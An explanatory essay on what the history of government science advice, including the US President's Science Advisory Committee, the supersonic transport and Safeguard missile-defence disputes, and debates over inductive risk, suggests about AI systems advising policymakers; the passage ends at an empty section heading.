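# What the record of government science advice predicts for AI systems advising policymakers

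## What science advisers do, and how an AI system can fill the role

Science advice is expert analysis that governments use to make policy on subjects from vaccines to missile defence. An *advisory body* is any person, committee or office that gives a government such analysis but does not make the decision. An *AI adviser* is an AI system whose analysis or recommendations reach policymakers, directly or through their staff.

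Specialists disagree about what counts as science advice. *The Future of Science Advice*, Helen Pearson's 2024 feature in Nature, reported that some include only formal channels such as academies and chief advisers, while others include any way research informs policy, even a bureaucrat searching Google for a fact. The broader definition matters for AI because asking a chatbot a question is more like searching Google than convening an academy.

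### Kinds of advisory body

The simplest arrangement is a personal adviser, one expert with access to one leader. The British prime minister Harold Wilson appointed Solly Zuckerman as the country's first government chief scientific adviser in 1964, and many Commonwealth countries now have a similar post. Angela McLean, who later held the British post, described its limits in Rice University's *Why governments need science advice*. The adviser makes sure that good advice is available, McLean said, but "I cannot make them use that advice." McLean estimated that writing reports is about a tenth of the work and the rest is taking them to the people who should use them.

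A standing committee is a group of experts who meet over many years to give advice. One example is the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. Beckler (1991), in *A Decision-Maker's Guide to Science Advising*, held it up as a model because the secretary had ordered a written response to its conclusions, so its reports could not simply be ignored.

Some legislatures have their own science advice offices. At the Office of Technology Assessment, which served the US Congress, professional staff and consultants wrote the analysis, and a panel convened for each subject judged whether the analysis and policy options were sound.

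An international assessment panel reviews a whole field of research for many governments at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) is one such review. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and they, rather than the governments, had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*).

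These bodies differ most in their *mandate*, the written or customary terms that set whom an adviser serves, what it may be asked and what it may raise unasked. They also differ in how close they come to the decision. Margaret Thatcher said in 1989 that "advisers advise and ministers decide". When Nature asked science-policy specialists whether they agreed, about half of the 295 who answered did and more than a third did not. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. uses the term *honest broker* for an adviser who sets out the range of options and leaves the choice to others. Even an honest broker has to judge how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad each possible error would be (philosophers call this *inductive risk*).

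### When governments use advice

Sound analysis often goes unused. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues found that people act on expert information only when it is salient, credible and legitimate. Their argument reached a wider audience in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003).

- Relevance, which they call salience: the information bears on a choice that the decision-maker actually faces, and arrives at a useful time and scale.
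- Credibility: the audience regards the information as technically sound.
- Legitimacy: the audience believes that the process behind the information was fair and took account of the values and concerns of the people it affects.

The scheme starts with one scientist and one decision-maker. The only difficulty then is relevance, because the scientist has to find out what the decision-maker needs to know. A second scientist who disagrees with the first raises the problem of credibility, because the decision-maker must work out whom to believe. A second decision-maker with different interests raises the problem of legitimacy, because both decision-makers will want to know who framed the question and whose concerns went into the answer.

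Advice can be credible and legitimate but still be no use to the people it is meant for. Suppose a weather service accurately forecasts a season's total rainfall, using a process nobody objects to. The forecast doesn't help farmers choose a planting date, because they need to know when the rain will come. Similarly, the Global Biodiversity Assessment was a large scientific review meant for the countries that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. Those countries had little interest in the questions the assessors chose and largely ignored the answers.

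Cash and colleagues use the assessment of cod stocks off Newfoundland and Labrador as an example of failed legitimacy. Before the stocks collapsed, government scientists estimated their size partly from the offshore fleet's catches. Inshore fishermen were catching fewer fish, but the scientists had no comparable way to include that in the calculation. The inshore fishermen attacked the assessment mainly as unfair, but they were also pointing to evidence of decline, so the unfair process probably made the science worse as well. The case suggests that the three properties are less separate than they appear in the list.

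The rule sets a minimum for each property, and a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Meeting every minimum is harder because each audience applies its own standards and because improving one property can damage another. Advice becomes more relevant when politicians help shape the questions, for example, but the science can then look rigged. Keeping scientists separate from politicians protects their credibility but risks producing a report that nobody needs.

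People who cannot check a technical claim themselves judge its credibility by who took part, what procedure they followed, and whether the organisation has been right before. A minister reading a brief on epidemiology is usually in this position, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Other researchers have since applied the scheme widely, for example in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* and, for climate projections, in *From regional climate models to usable information*. The 2003 article drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*. That is a respectable base, but the four sets of cases in the 2002 paper concern groundwater, El Niño forecasts, crop breeding and fisheries, which are quite different from advising a cabinet. Cash and colleagues also say that the minimums exist but not where they lie. Anyone explaining a failure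 afterwards can therefore always find a property that fell short, so the scheme is a test only when someone applies it before the outcome is known. It also explains only whether people use advice, and governments can use advice that is wrong.

### How a language model produces a policy brief

Most AI advisers are built around a large language model, a program trained on text to produce more text. Suppose an official asks one for a two-page brief on ways to cut nitrate pollution in rivers. Five things determine the content of the brief, and the first two happen long before the official asks for it.

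1. *Training.* The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, and the model repeatedly predicts the next or missing words. Each error adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. The model picks up grammar, facts about nitrates and the usual shape of a policy brief, all from the same exercise.
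2. *Adjustment towards human preferences.* The developer trains the model further, rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they don't. This is a large part of why the model answers the question instead of merely continuing the text.
3. *The system prompt.* The developer, or the organisation running the tool, writes standing instructions that direct how the model responds. They might require a neutral tone or forbid recommendations. The official usually doesn't see them.
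4. *Retrieval.* Software searches a chosen collection of documents for passages that match the request, and adds them to the text that the model receives. *AI Insights*, the British government's guidance on generative AI, recommends this as one way to give a model access to an organisation's own data. If the collection lacks the key study on farm run-off, the brief may well lack it too.
5. *Generation.* The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word fragment or symbol), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the brief is complete. Because the selection involves chance, the same request can produce a different brief the next day.

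Newer systems add to the last two steps. A *reasoning system* writes out its working before it answers, and an *agent* can search the web and use other software while preparing its answer.

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) compares a language model to a calculator that returns a plausible continuation of a text instead of the correct number. The comparison is a fair warning that any single figure in a brief may be wrong, but it understates how capable these systems are. In 2025, reasoning systems were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist.

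Developers can reward a model for getting a proof or a piece of code right because they can check the result. They can check few of the answers in a policy brief this way, so training for those questions has to rely more on what human raters liked. Strong results in mathematics therefore don't by themselves show that a model's judgement about nitrate policy is equally good.

Ministers also have less indirect evidence of an AI model's credibility than of a human adviser's. A minister can ask where an epidemiologist trained and what colleagues think of the epidemiologist's work. For a model, the minister can look at test results and the developer's reputation, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models.

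### Three routes into government

An AI system can reach a policy decision in three ways, and it matters a good deal which one is under discussion.

| Route | Who sets it up | What it draws on | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A politician's private question | The politician picks a public chatbot; the company behind it writes the system prompt | Its training, perhaps the web, and whatever the politician types in | A well-read friend |
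| A staff tool | A department chooses the system and can add its own instructions | Often the department's own files | A research assistant |
| A formally appointed system | The government names it as a source of advice and gives it a mandate | Whatever the mandate allows | A chief adviser or standing committee |

An official can privately ask an AI system a question without a budget or an announcement, and colleagues may never find out. The company that provides the system can still see the question. *AI Insights* cautions officials that providers may use information entered into these services, and leaves officials responsible for checking the output.

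Policymakers see less of the AI tools their staff use. One example is Britain's Redbox, which *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) mentions as a way to streamline ministers' workflows. Fourie and colleagues list collecting, interpreting and synthesising information, and drafting, as the four jobs for such tools. They think models are perhaps most capable at drafting. A 2023 commentary in *Nature*, which CSET's *AI tools as science policy advisers* summarises, had already identified synthesising evidence and drafting policy briefs as uses for AI. A minister who reads the finished brief may not know which paragraphs a model drafted or which studies it left out.

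A formally appointed AI system would most resemble past advisory bodies, because somebody would have to write down whom it serves and what it may be asked. Most of the historical record concerns formally appointed bodies, so it is a better guide to an appointed system than to a chatbot on a politician's phone.

### How past cases can support a prediction

The method is to identify the condition that produced an outcome in a past case, then ask whether an AI adviser meets it. Nearly all the difficulty is in identifying the condition.

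The President's Science Advisory Committee was a group of outside scientists who advised American presidents. Beckler observed that it was most effective under Eisenhower and Kennedy, when the president's science adviser had the strongest access to the president, and that it declined under Johnson and Nixon as that access weakened. Besides letting the advisers deliver answers, access probably let them learn what the president was worried about, and it showed everyone else in the White House that the president wanted their advice. An AI adviser seems to have easy access in the sense that it can answer a president at any hour, but a chatbot subscription doesn't provide those other two benefits. The prediction for AI advisers therefore has to rest on the specific things access did, because "access" alone is too loose a description of the condition to carry over.

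Beckler also reports another explanation, that the committee lost influence because it gave advice the president didn't want on missile defence and a supersonic airliner. If the first explanation is right, an AI adviser will have influence if it is close to the decision. If the second is right, it will have influence until it gives unwelcome advice, and then someone will replace it or change its instructions. One case can't show which explanation is right.

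Cash and colleagues compared districts on the US Great Plains, where farmers were pumping groundwater faster than was sustainable. Some districts had intermediaries between scientists and water users, and others did not. In southwest Nebraska, a local water manager and a county agricultural agent brought farmers, state officials and federal scientists together to build a computer model of the groundwater. The farmers and officials supplied the questions, and the scientists still had their work peer reviewed. Several Texas districts had no such intermediaries, and by the late 1990s their managers wanted to limit pumping but lacked the analysis to persuade local people.

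The condition for success here seems to be a go-between whom both sides trust. An AI adviser partly meets this condition because it can explain hydrology in plain English quickly and cheaply. But the Nebraska manager had to comply with state regulations and worked for a locally elected board that could fire a manager who ignored local people. An AI adviser has no comparable accountability unless somebody builds it. The prediction is therefore that AI will help with translation but will not by itself supply the trust.

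Even careful predictions of this kind rest on few cases. There was one President's Science Advisory Committee and one Office of Technology Assessment, and nobody can rerun either with a single condition changed. Beckler complained in 1991 that no one had systematically worked out from experience the conditions for success or failure.

The cases that historians can study are also a skewed sample, because a public row leaves more evidence, such as hearings, memoirs and inquiries, than advice that works quietly. According to legend, Zuckerman would arrive in Downing Street during a crisis, speak and leave, and nothing would show afterwards that he had been involved. A record full of famous failures will make advice look more fragile than it is, and may exaggerate the importance of whatever the failures had in common.

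Most of the well-documented cases come from rich democracies, especially the United States and Britain. A researcher told Nature that at least half of the world's countries have no system with a chief adviser and staff. The record offers little basis for predicting what an AI adviser would do in a government that never had a human one.

Some of what made human advisers effective may also have no equivalent in software. Beckler thought that an adviser who couldn't accept the terms of the job should resign, and could then argue the case in public. If the possibility of resignation made leaders listen more carefully, making a model more accurate won't reproduce that effect.

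## The US President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957–1973

The President's Science Advisory Committee lasted sixteen years. Many scientists still regard its early years as the time when governments listened to them, but historians disagree about how much influence it had and why Richard Nixon abolished it.

### How the committee gained influence

Scientists had wanted a place near the president since the Second World War. In 1951 Harry Truman created a Science Advisory Committee inside the Office of Defense Mobilization, but he never asked it for advice. Its members nearly resigned together, according to *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007). At first, Dwight Eisenhower used the committee only slightly more than Truman had.

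On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and alarmed the American public. Eleven days later President Eisenhower met the Science Advisory Committee. Its chairman, the physicist Isidor Rabi, asked for a presidential science adviser, and James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), suggested that a committee support the adviser. By December Killian had the job and the committee had moved into the White House. Eisenhower needed both advice and a way to show voters that he was responding to Sputnik.

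Eisenhower met the scientists in person and acted on their advice. *The Rise and Fall of the Science Advisor to the President* (Pielke and Klein, 2009) reports that he also promised Killian access to information throughout the government. Each military service was promoting its own missile programme, and intelligence agencies were exaggerating Soviet strength. The scientists could examine the same evidence and had no missile programme of their own to promote. Shortly before his death, Eisenhower told Killian that they had seemed to be "there to help the country and not to help themselves." This was truer of their advice on weapons than on research funding, because the committee also wrote reports on strengthening American science and on particle accelerators, subjects in which physicists had an obvious interest.

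The committee's advice on nuclear testing shows how these advantages worked together. When Eisenhower asked about a test ban in 1955, he heard only opposition, from the atomic energy official Lewis Strauss and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence. Killian later appointed a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe, which studied whether the United States could detect Soviet tests, how the two arsenals compared and what a ban would do to American weapons laboratories. The full committee recommended an end to testing in principle, with one dissenting vote. Killian, Rabi and Bethe told Eisenhower that American weapons were better and that a ban would preserve the lead.

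The committee did have influence, but this was not a hard test of it, because Eisenhower already wanted a ban by then and the committee was giving him technical grounds for one.

### The 1963 pesticide report

Most of the committee's reports concerned military matters and were still secret in the early 1970s. The best-documented success, a report on pesticides, is therefore atypical. The fullest account is in *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), by two physicists who were generally critical of the advisory system.

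In June 1962 the *New Yorker* published parts of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about the harm that DDT and other synthetic pesticides were doing to wildlife and might be doing to people. Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, handed out copies at its next meeting and urged an independent investigation. John F. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, began one several months later, after Kennedy had also expressed concern, according to Primack and von Hippel's chapter *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*.

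The panel's nine members were three people from the committee, four from university faculties, the director of an agricultural research station and a conservationist from the Audubon Society. The Department of Agriculture and the chemical companies gave evidence but had no seats on the panel. The department's officials treated pesticides as an all-or-nothing choice and refused to discuss the drawbacks of individual chemicals. Carson spent nearly a day with the panel, and its members found her more moderate than they had expected from her book.

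The committee concluded that even "safe" pesticides had drawbacks to weigh against their benefits. It asked for studies of long-term effects such as cancer and birth defects, criticised federal campaigns to wipe out whole insect species, and recommended eventually eliminating persistent toxic pesticides. Kennedy published the committee's pesticide report on 15 May 1963, having already asked the responsible agencies to carry out its recommendations.

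The National Academy of Sciences had studied the same subject and produced much less. Its committee on pesticides and wildlife published nothing that any member of the relevant subcommittee opposed, and several members had close ties to the Department of Agriculture or to manufacturers. It devoted two pages to wildlife losses from agricultural pest control, when American farmers were using an estimated 3 billion pounds of pesticide preparations a year.

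Membership probably mattered more than the unanimity rule, since the president's panel also reached a consensus, and fairly quickly. A unanimity rule gives every member a veto, which does the most damage when some members have a stake in the answer. One comparison can't settle this, and the president's panel also had a client more interested in its advice and began work after Carson had made pesticides a public issue.

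Primack and von Hippel credit the report, and a broader one on the environment two years later, with starting to move federal policy away from mass eradication, but the change was slow. While the panel was still meeting, the Department of Agriculture sprayed Norfolk, Virginia, with a chemical considerably more toxic than DDT, over the panel's vigorous objections. Commercial misuse of persistent pesticides continued for another decade, until outside groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund helped to curb it. The committee also did not discover the problem itself. Primack and von Hippel think that without Carson, the government would probably have kept relying on the Academy's reports.

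### The supersonic transport and missile defence

Primack and von Hippel distinguish advising, in which advisers supply analysis that could change a decision, from *legitimising*, in which officials use the advisers' names to protect a decision from criticism. Secrecy makes legitimising easier because outsiders can't check what the advisers said.

The dispute over the supersonic transport, a proposed faster-than-sound airliner, shows the difference. Kennedy committed federal money to it in 1963 and named three possible reasons to stop: technical problems, poor economics, or sonic booms that disturbed the public too much. When Nixon took office in January 1969, he ordered two reviews, which Primack and von Hippel describe in *The Supersonic Transport*. In the first, a committee of senior officials received strongly unfavourable reports from its working panels, one of which concluded that a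 very high percentage of people affected would find the booms intolerable. In the second, outside experts led by Garwin recommended that the government end the development contracts.

Nixon announced in September 1969 that the project would continue. The administration tried to keep both reviews confidential, and Congressman Henry Reuss got only the first released. William Magruder, who directed the project, then said there was no evidence that significant environmental harm was likely. He called this "the considered opinion of the scientific authorities" who had advised the government.

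Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had opposed the supersonic transport in March 1969. A year later he wrote that he now shared the president's faith that American industry could solve its problems, and told a congressman, "I am a soldier." His successor, Edward David, campaigned for the aircraft and still refused to release the Garwin Report.

Garwin testified against the supersonic transport before congressional committees, which invited him after DuBridge mentioned the report in public. He explained that whenever Boeing missed its contract specifications, the Federal Aviation Administration issued easier ones. He also calculated that one supersonic transport would make as much airport noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off at once. The House approved funding in 1970 by only 176 votes to 172, the Senate rejected it that December by 52 to 41, and Congress ended the programme in 1971. Rigden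 writes that the science advisory committee's chairman publicly denounced the aircraft, but DuBridge and David, who held that post in turn, both supported it in public. The damaging testimony came from Garwin and from Russell Train, the chairman of the president's Council on Environmental Quality.

The defeat had other causes besides testimony. William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, had been running a citizens' campaign against sonic booms since 1967, and Congress was short of money. Primack and von Hippel think Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had other priorities, and that expert testimony settled the matter. They wanted more scientists to speak out, so they had some reason to emphasise the scientists' role.

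Two citizens sued to obtain the Garwin Report. In April 1971, Bazelon ruled in *Soucie v. David* (1971) that the science adviser's staff office was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act because it evaluated federal programmes as well as advising the president. The report came out that summer (Environmental Law Reporter, *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David*, 1971), too late to influence the votes in Congress.

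Nixon justified the secrecy by saying that some contributors had been promised confidentiality. Eisenhower had given a similar reason for withholding a report on military preparedness, although its authors wanted to publish a version without the military secrets. In *Toward an Open Advisory System*, Primack and von Hippel suggest a more plausible motive, that presidents did not want to give their critics ammunition. Congress began to limit such secrecy with a 1972 law on advisory committees.

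Missile defence caused a similar dispute. In 1969 Nixon asked for money to deploy Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. Former science advisers and committee members testified against it, and a professional society later attacked some of the critics' analysis. Defence officials also claimed scientific support. Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard said he had consulted Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had long advised the White House on weapons. Panofsky told senators that the two had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour.

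Advisers who corrected officials in public risked losing their access, perhaps to someone more compliant. Most stayed silent, which let officials mislead Congress. In the cases that Primack and von Hippel examined for *The Advisor's Dilemma*, only Garwin and Bethe took the initiative in making their concerns public. Other advisers directly contradicted officials only after being misquoted by name.

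### Why Nixon abolished it

In the autumn of 1972 the committee met to discuss how to improve its relations with the president, and learned that it had been dismissed. Guyford Stever, then director of the National Science Foundation, recalls in *Tumult* (2002) that he arrived late and found the members leaving. "We've been fired," the physicist Luis Alvarez told him. In January 1973 Nixon announced that he was abolishing the adviser's staff office, and moved most of its work to the foundation. Physics Today's *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser* (2016) presents the committee's end as a response to David's resignation that month, but by Stever's account the members were dismissed before David resigned.

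The usual explanation for why Nixon dismantled the science advisory system is disloyalty. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, for example, attributes his decision to the public disaffection of some leading scientists. The administration was clearly hostile. Stever found that even the committee's name was anathema in the White House, and when he said that the government still needed something like it, Nixon's aides told him it was out of the question.

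Disagreement alone can't explain why Nixon abolished the committee, because it had always disagreed with powerful people. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's second science adviser, recalled similar battles with the military in the early years. The difference, he said in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors*, was that those had stayed secret. Relations had also soured before Nixon took office. Wiesner recalled that Lyndon Johnson had clashed with the scientists over space and the supersonic transport before he became president. Stever thinks it simplistic to blame missile defence alone. Nixon's reorganisation also abolished the space council and the emergency preparedness office, which had played no part in these quarrels.

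Another explanation is that the committee lost its cohesion. The original members were mostly physical scientists who had worked together during the war. Rigden argues that as social scientists, biomedical researchers and people from industry joined, the committee changed from a team into a collection of specialists. This seems to me to explain the committee's earlier decline better than its abolition.

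The pesticide report succeeded with a mixed panel on a biological subject. Scientists largely agreed on missile defence, where the quarrel was worst. One senator could not find any former presidential science adviser who favoured deployment.

The third explanation is that presidents had other experts. Pielke and Klein report that about 350 scientists advised the federal government in 1950, and about 8,000 sat on its advisory committees by 2003. Most of this growth seems to have come before 1973, early enough that it could help explain Nixon's decision. In the early 1970s, Primack and von Hippel counted about 8,000 scientists on the National Academies' committees alone, who they estimated made up nearly half of the executive branch's advisory system. The two counts cover different committees, however, so they are only roughly comparable.

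Stever writes that under Eisenhower, the science adviser and the committee were almost the only voices on national security in the White House. Kennedy's aide McGeorge Bundy then enlarged the National Security Council's staff, which took over much of that work. By 1969 Nixon could say that he relied on the Defense Department for technical judgments about missile defence.

These explanations fit together reasonably well. The spread of expertise made the committee easier to do without, and public opposition gave Nixon a reason to want it gone. Nobody can say whether he would have kept a loyal committee he no longer needed.

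### Was there a golden age?

Pielke and Klein argue that the science adviser was highly influential only briefly after Sputnik, and that scientists have since mythologized those years. They interviewed seven advisers who had served presidents from Johnson to George W. Bush. Donald Hornig, Johnson's adviser, could not remember the president ever asking him to settle a scientific question. Edward David, who advised Nixon, recalled the president ordering him to cut off all federal funds to MIT, whose president had annoyed the White House. David took no action, and the order lapsed.

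They also point to political interference under Eisenhower. In 1954 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the atomic bomb project, faced hearings on his loyalty and never worked for the government again. Earlier, the commerce secretary had dismissed the head of the National Bureau of Standards after the bureau found that a battery additive did not work, then reinstated him under public pressure.

This evidence is stronger on the decline than on the supposed golden age. None of the seven had been science adviser to Eisenhower or Kennedy, and both episodes happened before the committee entered the White House. A stronger example comes from Hornig, who sat on the committee under Kennedy. Physics Today reports that the committee advised against a Moon landing because of the cost. Kennedy liked his scientists, but he overruled them and went ahead with the largest technical project of the decade.

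### Dependence on one client

The committee had influence only while the president trusted it. Confidentiality helped it win that trust but left it with few allies, because Congress and the public rarely saw its work. Congress had sixty days to object to Nixon's reorganisation and did not. It had recently created its own advisory office, and one congressman told Stever that he supposed the president could organise the White House any way he wanted.

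In 1976 Congress established the science adviser's office by law. The new office was harder to abolish, but its director had to testify before Congress when asked. Pielke (2015), in *Lessons from 50 Years of Science Advice to the US President*, argues that this keeps the adviser out of the inner circle, because presidents don't want someone in the room whom Congress can question about the conversation. Neal Lane, who advised Bill Clinton, told Pielke and Klein that the adviser is outside that circle simply because the people closest to a president have usually worked on the campaign.

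An AI adviser that a leader adopts by personal choice would not be established by law, so the leader could drop it as easily as Nixon dropped the committee.

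## Separating analysis from advocacy, from the missile-defence dispute onward

The Operations Research Society of America attacked critics of the Safeguard missile defence. Its members used mathematics to study how organisations and weapons systems perform. In 1971 the society tried to judge whether scientists had given the Senate analysis or advocacy, and many people concluded that it had taken a side itself.

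### How many missiles would survive?

In March 1969 the Nixon administration gave Safeguard a new main purpose, protecting the country's 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos. Officials then had to show that a Soviet attack could destroy those missiles. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, said in May that fewer than 100 of more than 1,000 American missiles might survive an attack in 1975, according to *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (the Press, 1969). Foster assumed that the Soviet Union, which had a little over 200 SS-9 missiles at the time, would have 500 by 1975, each with three warheads.

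Two outside experts gave senators very different estimates of how much of the Minuteman force would survive. Albert Wohlstetter, a University of Chicago strategist who supported Safeguard, estimated 5%. George Rathjens, a veteran weapons analyst who opposed it, estimated 25% or more. The fullest account of the quarrel is *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (1972), by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. He pointed out that either calculation required only high-school mathematics, and that both men would have got the same answer if they had used the same assumptions.

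One disputed assumption was *reprogramming*, in which the attacker sees which missiles have failed and sends others to the same targets. As a simplified example, suppose the attacker sends 1,250 warheads at 1,000 silos, 80% of them arrive, and each one that arrives has a 95% chance of destroying its silo. (The 95% was Wohlstetter's assumption, and the other figures are illustrative.) If the attacker must assign every warhead in advance, 750 silos get one warhead and 250 get two, and about 19% of the silos survive. If the attacker can replace every failure, each silo gets one working warhead and 5% survive.

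Wohlstetter told senators that there were well-known ways to reprogram missiles. Rathjens knew of no evidence that the Soviet Union used them, and did not believe that the United States did. The two men also disagreed about the accuracy of Soviet warheads and the strength of the silos. All three disagreements involved forecasts for 1975, which nobody could yet check.

### The society's inquiry

The Senate approved Safeguard in August 1969, after a test vote of 51 to 50. That November Wohlstetter, a member of the society, asked it to examine the professional conduct of his opponents, who were not members and refused to take part. A committee of six spent 21 months on the inquiry and faulted six scientists, including Rathjens and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser. According to a newspaper column reprinted in the Congressional Record's *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation*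 (1971), one of the committee's main findings was that they had failed to "distinguish properly between the roles of analyst and advocate".

Some of the criticism was fair. Rathjens had said Wohlstetter assumed the Soviet Union could replace all its failed missiles, but Wohlstetter had assumed it could not replace 15% of them. Rathjens admitted the mistake in a letter printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971). The federation was a lobby group, and its chairman, Marvin Goldberger, had testified against Safeguard. The federation also printed the view of Howard Margolis, an analyst who had written a long report on the debate. Margolis thought Rathjens had at first overstated how safe the missiles were, but had publicly retreated from that claim two months before the Senate voted.

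The larger problem was that the committee examined almost nothing except whether the missiles needed protecting. Doty distinguishes this from two other questions the Senate had to answer: whether Safeguard would protect them, and whether having it was worth the political drawbacks and risk. Safeguard's supporters had concentrated on the need for protection and its opponents on whether the system would work, so the committee left out most of the opponents' case.

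Leslie Edie, the society's vice president, defended the inquiry's narrow scope as a practical limit, since even that produced a 63-page critique. *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972) contains 19 letters, including Edie's reply to Douglas Brooks. Brooks thought the committee had overlooked the purpose of counting surviving missiles, which was to decide how much extra protection the missiles needed.

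The committee treated the two sides differently even within its narrow question. Safeguard's supporters had suggested that Soviet submarines could explode warheads above the silos to "pin down" the Minutemen while other weapons destroyed American bombers on the ground. The committee said that anyone who doubted this must consider every reasonable tactic and show that none would work. Richard Garwin, who had taken no public part in the Safeguard debate, replied that nobody had yet proposed a reasonable one. But the committee did not require Wohlstetter to show that either country could carry out reprogramming, and it spent nine pages suggesting how this might be done.

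Five of the thirteen officers and council members who voted on the report opposed its release. They objected that the society was acting as a quasi-judicial body without ground rules or the power to call witnesses, and that nobody had refereed the report. Philip Morse, the society's first president, protested that the society now appeared to be generally in favour of the military, and threatened to resign if most members approved. Howard Berger, one of the committee's six members, had been a Pentagon official responsible for strategic systems during the debate. The committee also included people who had opposed missile defence in 1969, according to a column in the Congressional Record.

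The report's reception suggests that it changed few minds. Among the well-informed people Doty knew, every opponent of missile defence criticised the report, and every supporter but one favoured it. Donald Rumsfeld, then a White House counsellor, congratulated the society's president and predicted that experts would be "considerably more careful" when they testified.

### The guidelines

The society also issued general guidelines for its profession, and even Brooks admired them. Under the guidelines, analysts should report their key assumptions, test how much the result changes when those assumptions change, say what the study did not consider, and avoid personal attacks.

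The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reprinted the guidelines and urged the Pentagon to adopt something similar. Its survey of military computer models, *Advantages and Limitations of Computer Simulation in Decision Making* (1973), had found that a significant number had gone without independent review or tests of their assumptions. The Pentagon endorsed the principles but replied that its existing rules were adequate.

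The committee broke its own rule about testing assumptions. Doty noticed that 500 SS-9s was the number that made Safeguard look most useful, but the committee never pointed this out. With many fewer SS-9s, enough Minutemen would survive without a defence, and with many more, the attack would overwhelm Safeguard. Senators would have learned more from a sentence explaining this than from the argument over 5% and 25%.

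Under the guidelines, analysts should also report only to the sponsor of a study unless the sponsor directs otherwise. This rule is sensible for a consultant but doesn't help an adviser whose sponsor is misrepresenting the results to Congress. Garwin complained that the society had raised the problem of public disagreement with a client without addressing it.

### How much evidence is enough?

A fairer committee would still have had to decide how much proof to demand. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this decision always involves values. Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so a scientist who accepts a claim must judge that the evidence is strong enough, given how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people rightly want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that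 a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

This is the problem of inductive risk. As an example of how it enters advice, suppose there is a 10% chance that a chemical is harmful, and that a ban would cost 10 units and prevent all the harm. The ban is worthwhile if the chance of harm multiplied by the cost of the harm is more than 10 units.

| If the harm would cost | Banning pays when the chance of harm is above | Expected harm at a 10% chance | Better choice |
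|---|---|---|---|
| 200 units | 5% | 20 units | Ban |
| 40 units | 25% | 4 units | No ban |

An adviser who values the harm at 40 units needs the chance of harm to be above 25% before recommending a ban. If the chance is 10%, this adviser may write that "there is no convincing evidence of harm". An adviser who values the harm at 200 units would find the same evidence convincing. A minister who reads the sentence can't tell which figure the adviser used, or even that there was one. The sentence depends on how much the adviser thinks people's health is worth, although it sounds like a statement about toxicology. An AI model can write the same sentence without anyone having chosen a figure.

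In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner by arguing that scientists should report how probable each claim is, rather than accept or reject it, and let decision-makers supply the values. The same claim can matter to many decisions, and a mistake may be disastrous in one and trivial in another, so no single standard of proof would suit them all. Jeffrey's adviser would tell the minister that the chance of harm is 10%, and the minister could then work out that a ban is worthwhile if the harm would exceed 100 units.

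That is much better than "no convincing evidence", and there seems little reason for an adviser who has a probability to withhold it. But Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that anyone who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the claim that it is 10%. Jeffrey thought a person could have a degree of confidence without first accepting a further claim about it.

Later philosophers raised a more practical difficulty, that scientists make choices long before they have a probability to report. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) gives the example of studies testing whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Counting borderline growths as cancerous raises the risk of a false alarm, while leaving them out raises the risk of missing a real danger.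 Scientists face similar choices when they select a model or decide which data to trust.

Suppose counting the borderline growths puts the chance that our chemical is harmful at 10%, and leaving them out puts it at 4%. If the harm would be a loss of 200 units, leaving them out lowers the expected harm from 20 units to 8, and the ban is no longer worth imposing. The minister has supplied the values, as Jeffrey wanted, but the pathologist's choice about the borderline growths has determined whether the ban is justified.

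Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) defended a position close to Jeffrey's, arguing that advisers can hedge their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. For the chemical, an adviser could report a 4% to 10% chance of harm. A ban would then clearly be worthwhile if the harm would cost more than 250 units, and clearly not if it would cost less than 100. Between those figures, the minister would know that the advice did not settle the matter.

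Hedging with a range works well when the range is narrow enough to be useful and someone has time to calculate it, but often neither is true. Primack and von Hippel observed in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* that governments never have adequate information for decisions of this kind, and that waiting for better information is itself a decision. They thought someone who knows the technical evidence is best placed to estimate the risks of being wrong. That is a good reason to ask advisers for such judgements, provided they show how they made them.

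### Who draws the line between science and policy

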